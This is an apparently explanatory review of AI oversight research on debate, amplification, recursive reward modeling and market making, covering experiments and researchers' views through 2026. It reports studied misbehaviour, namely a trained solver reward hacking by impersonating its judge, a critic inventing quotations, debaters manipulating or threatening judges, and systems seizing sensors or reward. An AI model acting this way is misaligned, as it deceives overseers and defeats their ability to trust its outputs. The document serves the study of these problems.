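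Debate helped models less consistently than it helped people. When they judged without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did.

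Some of the information gap remains even without hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 has more information about supersonic aircraft than most people, and its readers had no source to check its claims against, whereas judges in the story experiments could rely on verified quotes. Carro and colleagues therefore tested whether debate helps people who lack knowledge under these harder conditions. A correct claim could win because it was better supported or simply because it sounded more plausible.

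Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss each debate, after instructing some judges to begin with true beliefs and others with false ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. The researchers suggest that the result from the single-model panels could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This evidence against the claim is weak, because the judges may have been following their instructions rather than responding to the arguments.

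### Training the debaters

All of these 2026 results measure how well a judge does with help. The goal, as Michael noted in a 2024 talk, is to use the judge's verdicts to train a model that gives more accurate answers. Early attempts at training used the hidden-story questions. Ansh Radhakrishnan described one in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which did not significantly increase judge accuracy. Arnesen's group did get an increase the following year. In both cases, the debaters had to argue for an assigned answer, so training could make them better at arguing but could not teach them which answer to choose.

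In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a game to test the wider goal on competition-style mathematics problems.

1. Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r.
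4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model from both roles. The judge never changes.

In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge scores Alice's solution without a critique. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train another model as an approximate upper limit. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

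Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

With Bob, this didn't happen, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

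| Training signal | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but say this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider stable accuracy during training more important, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

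The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably end in judge hacking. Even with a limit, Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording and almost stopped conceding, despite being prompted to confirm correct solutions.

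Weakening the judge made both the problem and the benefit of a longer debate easier to see. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal from Alice made the verdicts more reliable and restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little, but they tested only the judge's verdicts on untrained debaters, and they say that such exchanges may still be useful in training. The results may differ because a trained critic learns to bluff, which gives the rebuttal something to correct.

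They also prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she eventually solved problems about as well as before. But a prompt is easy to override, so this result doesn't show that debate would correct a model that had learned a harmful objective and had reasons to hide it.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. They attribute the difference in results partly to the easier problems used by Wells and colleagues, which the model could mostly solve before training. Guan and Hou trained small models on prover-estimator debate and saw no clear improvement. The evidence that debate training works on problems the judge can see therefore comes mainly from one group,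 one subject and one family of models.

Mathematics may also be poorly suited to this test, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. If Bob finds a flawed step, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. The judge then loses some of the advantage of having to check only a single disputed step.

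### Critics that help the judge

Recursive reward modeling also gives the judge a model's criticism, but the critic is an assistant from an earlier round of training, not an opponent in the same game. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed that a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code written by models. Elasky and colleagues cite both results and add that the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticize. Recursive reward modeling depends on which of these effects is stronger, since the previous agent criticizes each new one.

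The results from Elasky and colleagues apply to this scheme almost as much as to debate. Their critic earned no reward for winning and was free to agree, so it behaved more like an assistant than an opponent. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement.

The evidence is less clear on whether a helpful critic is enough for training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob with a critic that did not learn during training. The results were similar to or worse than those with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside Alice. Gould and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould's team generated several outputs and kept those the judge preferred, rather than training the models. Adding critiques improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well added little.

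The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of several answers puts less pressure on the critic than thousands of training updates, during which the solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. If that is the explanation, recursive reward modeling would need to update its assistants often, or keep the user involved enough to notice when the agent has learned what the assistants miss.

Kenton and colleagues also tried training a critic to be helpful. With Alice's model fixed, they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending or attacking her solution. Bob improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for giving the correct verdict himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. So Bob could learn to tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant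 to change its verdict. An assistant in recursive reward modeling would face the same difficulty. The experiment also used correct answers to train Bob, and these would not exist for the tasks recursive reward modeling is meant for.

### Market making without training

Gho and colleagues tested market making on questions about common misconceptions, everyday moral dilemmas, justice, moral common sense and general knowledge. In their version, M gives a claim and its reasoning with each probability. The trader, a copy of the same model, replies with one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible without making anything up.

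The results cover 16 models on five sets of questions. M's last prediction was more accurate than its first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other 22. The table gives the average change for each family of models, in percentage points.

| Models | Misconceptions | Moral dilemmas | General knowledge | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
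| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Some averages depend heavily on one model. The largest Llama model gained 17 points on misconception questions, and without it the average Llama gain on those questions drops from 5 points to 1. Gho and colleagues say that medium-sized models benefit most, which fits the Qwen results better than it fits this Llama result.

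The experiment involves no training. M has no loss, the trader earns no reward, and both follow written prompts. The trader is prompted to behave the way Hubinger's reward is supposed to make it behave, so the experiment can't show whether the reward would work. The trader is also prompted to be honest, which Hubinger's adversary would have no direct incentive to be.

The measure of success differs as well. If Hubinger's training worked, M's first prediction would already account for the arguments, so they would hardly change it, and the gain Gho and colleagues measure would be close to zero. A large gain shows that the arguments contain something M's earlier prediction didn't account for, which is useful to know before training but isn't evidence that training would succeed. Some of the gain might also come from having M predict again. A version in which M makes the same number of predictions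 without a trader would separate the two effects.

### Comparisons between schemes

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but that debate sometimes improved more over its own baseline. They do not give the rules of the debates or the scores for each model, so it is impossible to tell whether the two methods had the same judge or used the same amount of computation.

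Most other experiments compare one scheme with a simpler alternative. The table shows how far they kept the conditions equal.

| Experiment | Comparison | Same judge? | Equal computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Amplification with training on correct answers | No, the alternative needed no human or script | No, amplification used about twice as much per question |
| Elasky and colleagues | Debate with consultancy | Yes | Only in an additional test on code |
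| Carro and colleagues | Debate with consultancy | Same models, but different people | No, debate had two speakers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debate training with a judge alone | Yes | No, debate needed more training steps |
| Gho and colleagues | M's last prediction with its first | No separate judge | No, up to ten predictions against one |

In the additional test, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, so that consultancy would use about as much computation as debate. Debate still did better, which suggests that the critic contributes more than extra text on code. They haven't run the same test on the visual puzzles.

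Kenton and colleagues also tested two alternatives that resemble parts of amplification. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions, as in the reinforcement learning version of amplification that Christiano compared with debate, but without subquestions. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. In the second, Alice had to divide her solution into short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply, perhaps because she spent effort on the format instead of the mathematics. Neither is a fair test of amplification, because the judge had no model to consult. But they show that comparing answers, or writing them in small steps, isn't enough to protect a weak judge.

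Engels and colleagues compared oversight games more systematically in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025). They studied debate, the party game Mafia, a game about finding hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They rated the players' strength on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger opponent. In all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the opponent became stronger. They report that debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength. However, debate is the only one of the four schemes in this report that they tested, and the games involve different tasks, so the ranking may reflect which task is easier to oversee.

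## Why researchers moved from amplification to debate

Most of these experiments came after researchers had chosen which scheme to work on. By 2019, the people at OpenAI who had proposed amplification and debate were concentrating on debate. Their evidence at the time was theoretical arguments, toy experiments and some games between people. They stated some of their reasons publicly, and the rest are inferred from what they did next.

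### One team, two proposals

The change was only a partial break. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both of OpenAI's 2018 papers on amplification and debate, and Christiano dates his main argument for debate to 2015. Geoffrey Irving, who came up with the debate proposal, told Filan (2022) in episode 16 of the podcast AXRP that he, Christiano and Amodei had begun with thought experiments and small mathematical models. They then wanted to try out methods in which people and machines talk problems through, which required language models.

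In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving were the main researchers on OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team. The team wanted a way for non-experts to get correct and helpful answers from experts. As Barnes and colleagues point out, a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson has a reason to be lazy or wrong. They expected a reward based on human ratings to have the same effect on a model with more knowledge of physics than any person. This similarity is a reason to study human experts, but not to prefer debate to amplification, and the team described its work as closely related to both.

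An outside observer said in an online discussion that researchers had written less about debate than about amplification, but that Christiano's team at OpenAI seemed to be working mostly on debate. This was only an impression, but it fits the team's own account of late 2019.

The team did not focus on debate for long. By April 2021, when Barnes spoke to Filan, she had stopped working on it and Christiano was starting his own research organization. Barnes described amplification and debate as different ways of using the same tree of questions. Amplification imitates small parts of the tree and then larger ones, while debate follows a single path through a tree that the models already represent internally. On this view, the team kept the idea behind amplification when it changed methods.

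### Stated and inferred reasons

Four reasons could explain the preference for debate. The table separates what people said from what their statements can explain.

| Reason | Who gave it | How far it explains the move |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent directs training to buried errors | Christiano, who dates it to 2015 | His stated reason for favoring debate, though he went on publishing about amplification |
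| The human doesn't have to find the subquestions | Irving and colleagues in 2018 | A stated advantage of debate. Its influence on the team's choice is inferred |
| Debate fits reinforcement learning | Christiano, who doubted that a model could imitate the assisted human well enough | Inferred. His doubts count against imitation, and amplification can use reinforcement learning too |
| Debate is easier to test | Barnes and Richard Ngo in 2021 | Stated, but after the team had done most of its work |

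The last reason has the most direct support. Barnes compared the three people needed for a debate with the 30 needed for a modest amplification tree. Ngo regards debate as one type of amplification and thinks its specific rules make it easier for more people to study than the broad idea of amplification. Because the game has an adversary, researchers also naturally ask how a player could exploit the rules. Ngo cites cross-examination as an insight that came from asking this question.

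Barnes also told Filan that she first became interested in debate because it seemed a reasonable summary of the best anyone could expect.

It makes sense to study a scheme first if it is easy to test, but it may still fail the tests. The OpenAI team's tests of debate revealed the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Where the OpenAI researchers went next

Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, and that researchers would need another method to extract all of a model's knowledge. Christiano had been working on one called imitative generalization.

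Suppose every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing in snow. An ordinary model may learn to recognize the snow and fail to recognize a husky on grass. Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions that help people label the photographs correctly. People also judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves. "If there is snow, it's a husky" fits the photographs, but anyone who knows what a dog is will find a description of fur and ears more plausible. People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels.

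Barnes said that nobody had a practical version. The instructions would have to be about as easy to optimize as a large neural network, but still in a form that a person could understand and question.

Christiano next worked on a related problem at his new organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* deals with a model that predicts what a set of sensors will show. The predicted future may look good only because somebody has tampered with the sensors. The model may have information about the tampering, so the problem is how to train it to report such things when the sensors don't show them. ARC considers this problem central to many aspects of alignment. Obfuscated arguments may have driven Christiano from debate to latent knowledge, but this is an inference from the order of events.

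Irving was still working on debate in July 2022, when he led DeepMind's scalable alignment team. Filan asked him then what had happened to debate, and he said he was still building up to it. He divided the problem into two parts. The first is getting a model to try to explain itself instead of deceiving people or ignoring the task, and he placed Christiano's work on latent knowledge there. The second is making the explanation useful when the full reasons are too long for anyone to read. If a model bases an answer on 100 terabytes of data, for example, a person needs to see the small part that would most affect whether they agree. Irving placed his own work in the second part and thought a solution would need both.

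His projects at DeepMind were groundwork for debate. GopherCite trained a language model to support its answers with quotes. Quotes help because a debate has to end in facts that the judge can check, and facts that everyone already knows are too few for most interesting questions. In another project, a language model wrote around a million questions meant to make a second model behave badly, and a classifier picked out the questions that worked.

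Irving had also changed his mind about the rule in the 2018 game that the judge stays silent until the end. He now thought it obvious that the judge should be able to ask questions and state a provisional view, so that the debaters can correct misunderstandings. Training might produce this behavior by itself, because a debater who expects to win has a reason to find out whether the judge agrees while it can still change strategy. Filan worried that debaters who learned more about the judge would be better at manipulating them. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe anyway if his safety depended on a malicious debater understanding the judge poorly.

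He told Filan that debate, in the most general sense, means having models criticize themselves, and he was fairly confident that future systems would do this. He was less sure about the rest of the scheme, and said that researchers had not yet resolved most of the major uncertainties. He also accepted that the work could speed up AI development, since a method that gets strong performance out of weak human feedback is useful for more than safety.

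Even at DeepMind, debate was mainly one team's program. According to a description of the company's safety work from this period, Irving's team was building towards debate and its generalizations, while a separate alignment team explored a wide range of other approaches. Irving later moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he co-wrote the 2025 safety case.

### Two later supporters

In January 2021, after Barnes and Christiano had published their negative results, Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research in *Why I'm excited about Debate*. He had at first thought debate impractical because debates between people are so often a poor guide to the truth. He changed his mind after he started comparing debates to games of Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about the others they could have played. Debates between people don't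 provide this kind of evidence because the speakers can't anticipate enough of the other possible arguments.

Ngo thought this gave debate an advantage over recursive reward modeling, which has to carry out the whole tree of evaluations. He may have overstated this work, because an assistant that has finished training can answer directly, without rerunning the levels below it. Ngo also noted that Jan Leike seemed to have much shallower trees in mind. Ngo accepted that recursive reward modeling can train agents that act in the world, but no longer considered this so important. He argued that most of the value of a major scientific advance lies in its main ideas, which a system that only answers questions could supply. Such a system could also do safety research, which would help people build agents later.

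The negative results did not discourage Ngo much, because the physics problems were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. The debaters also couldn't settle a dispute by making a prediction and testing it, as scientists do. And he thought it unrealistic to demand everything a model knows, since even cooperative people can't explain many of their intuitions. To prevent an existential catastrophe, debate would only have to be accurate enough to detect one coming. But he was not convinced that debate would remove unsafe goals that a model had already acquired, and he didn't think any other technique would, either.

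In December 2023, Samuel Bowman described debate as the main agenda he and his collaborators at New York University and Anthropic were pursuing for scalable oversight. He had the narrower goal of getting language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. He cared more about being able to trust the answers than about getting an answer to every question. He also expected models to have fewer opportunities to deceive people if people could reliably find out what the models believed.

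An audience member suggested that science relies on peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman answered that this works because we can usually assume they do believe it, and that a language model's motives are harder to know. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect and two opposing sides present their evidence.

In Bowman's version of debate, unlike the 2018 proposal, the judge has to understand a complete argument before deciding. Bowman therefore gave up the hope of checking an enormous tree by following one path, which was central to Ngo's and Christiano's cases for debate. He kept the opponent mainly because he didn't want to rely on a person to spot every flaw alone.

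The first results at Anthropic encouraged him. Training raised the debaters' strength by about 100 Elo points, enough to win about 64% of debates against an untrained debater. He reported that the judge's accuracy also improved, but the written update on this work reports no significant increase.

### Preferences for other schemes

Evan Hubinger took part in the early discussions about debate, though it was not his first choice. He warned the OpenAI team that attacking an argument might be easier than building one, which is one reason the debate rules give both debaters the same opportunities. He and Barnes also considered a debater who abandons the question and threatens the judge with horrible suffering for choosing the other side.

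In 2020 he preferred imitative amplification. Like market making, which he designed, it allows per-step myopia, a property he hoped to inspect for. He later came to doubt that imitation would be capable enough but still wanted a myopic objective, so myopia seems to have mattered more to him than imitative amplification itself.

Leike had preferred recursive reward modeling since his time at DeepMind, where he worked for four years on it and on learning from human feedback. According to *24*, another episode of the podcast (Filan, 2023), he joined OpenAI in early 2021 and was co-leading its new superalignment team by July 2023. He therefore arrived at about the time the debate group was breaking up. OpenAI's emphasis may have changed as much because of who worked there as because of any judgment about the schemes, though this too is an inference.

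In December 2022, Leike described OpenAI's approach as human feedback, AI-assisted evaluation and automated alignment research. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues from the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike says this claim also underlies debate to some extent. One of his examples is the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Even so, two committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers.

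That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a conference that rejects most papers produces a lot of agreement by chance. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting the papers with the highest ratings, which is harder to explain this way. But the reviewers were mostly reading honest work. Leike himself warns that a malicious system could hide a flaw that a reviewer has never heard of, such as a backdoor planted by controlling only the randomness in a training run. If nobody dares to run a piece of code for fear of what it might do, rewriting it could be easier than checking it.

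Leike argued that recursive reward modeling only has to work until people can supervise a system that makes progress on alignment faster than they can. Such a system wouldn't need long-term goals or a permanent memory, and people wouldn't have to judge it by its long-term results in the real world. Leike left open how much easier evaluation is when there is no feedback from the real world at all. Ngo made a similar argument for debate, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the goal.

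Leike's team also measured something relevant to Christiano's new problem. They compared how often a model could recognize a flaw in its own answer with how often it mentioned the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean the model could recognize flaws it wasn't reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models got larger, which worried Leike.

In a separate online discussion of Leike's approach, a commenter identified a more basic difference between amplification and recursive reward modeling. An overseer can judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, or judge the results afterwards. Judging proposals ignores what the AI system knows about the consequences but the overseer doesn't, so the trained system may be less useful. Judging results rewards whatever makes them look good, and a capable system could achieve that by seizing control of the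 sensors or the reward itself. The commenter leaned towards judging proposals and understood Leike to give results a larger role, but thought most real systems would combine the two. At the time, the commenter considered neither problem very serious but expected both to grow.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said he was still most interested in supervising AI on hard tasks. He preferred this description to "supervising systems smarter than us" because it made the problem clearer to him.

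### Critics of the whole approach

Some critics doubt that the choice between the schemes matters much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied to Ngo by describing a hypothetical system that produces sentences and learns from a person's ratings of them. He assumed that the system pursues only high ratings, though he thinks achieving this is at least 90% of the difficulty in real life. Even then, he expects the system to learn to "break the operator", because people can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a certain level of pressure.

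He explained this with a simple model. Let v be the true value of an answer and d the error in its rating, so that the rating is u = v + d. If v and d are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average true value of answers with rating u is

u × variance of v / (variance of v + variance of d).

When true values and rating errors have equal variance, an answer rated 3 has a true value of 1.5 on average. When the variance of the errors is ten times larger, an answer rated 11 has an average true value of only 1. Real ratings are probably worse, since errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others, and a strong search will find the kinds with larger errors.

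Ngo agreed with the argument and considered it a reason to use debate, which might help people reliably judge more complex arguments. He accepted that debate would eventually fail too. He hoped it would work long enough for researchers to find a better solution, but had no strong intuition about whether it would. Another commenter thought that a person who checks single steps of a mathematical proof without seeing the others would be much harder to exploit, and that debate might work if researchers could divide other arguments the same way.

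Yudkowsky's objection applies to any scheme that rewards approval or persuasion, so it doesn't cover imitative amplification. But in a passage that a commenter quoted in the same discussion, he argues that an exact imitation of a person is harder to build than something more capable. To imitate a pocket calculator, you need all of its abilities as well as your own.

A third commenter, Charlie Steiner, questioned the comparison with Go, where the rules are fixed and only the search is difficult. Steiner objected that an argument in a debate about morality may exploit a quirk in the judge, and that repairing such quirks would be the real work of alignment. When Steiner asked whether debate could instead check that a proposed AI system matches a written specification, Ngo said he was more interested in using debate to assess training methods and approaches to AI research.

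The commenter who had bet that debate would become deceptive at a relatively low level of capability advised new researchers to think about debate long enough to see which assumptions it needs, and then work on those assumptions. The commenter expected plenty of debate schemes but too few principled arguments for using them safely. When someone replied that debate only has to work up to a point, the commenter answered that nobody knows when it will fail catastrophically.

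### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has the most explicit commitment to debate. Its 2025 safety case proposes training an honest research agent through debate, and the institute presents the open problems in that argument as a research program. In a comment on the prover-estimator protocol from the same year, Irving hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and for new datasets to test whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice. His emphasis on both theory and experiments continues the program he helped start at OpenAI.

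Google DeepMind includes debate under the broader name "amplified oversight". In an online discussion, a critic objected that the approach assumes developers can give a debater the goal of finding the truth. A defender replied that only the judge needs this goal. The debaters have to be capable enough to play well, although the defender accepted that reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best play. The defender also said that a debate about an agent's actions can happen after the agent has finished, so nobody has to keep interrupting it. Such a debate can improve later training, but it comes too late to prevent a harmful action. Zachary Kenton, who tested debate with colleagues at DeepMind in 2024, later published the 2026 experiments in which debate training reduced reward hacking.

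It is harder to tell what OpenAI and Anthropic rely on in 2026, because Leike described OpenAI's approach in 2022 and Bowman described the work at Anthropic in 2023. Leike presented AI-assisted evaluation as central and debate as a related method. Bowman spoke for a group of collaborators, not for Anthropic as a whole.

Only a few closely connected groups prefer debate in the strict sense, a zero-sum game between two models. Irving took the idea from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK institute, and Bowman credits the work of Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Barnes. Using models to criticize other models' work has much wider support. Leike wanted it for recursive reward modeling, and Irving was most confident that this part of debate would last.
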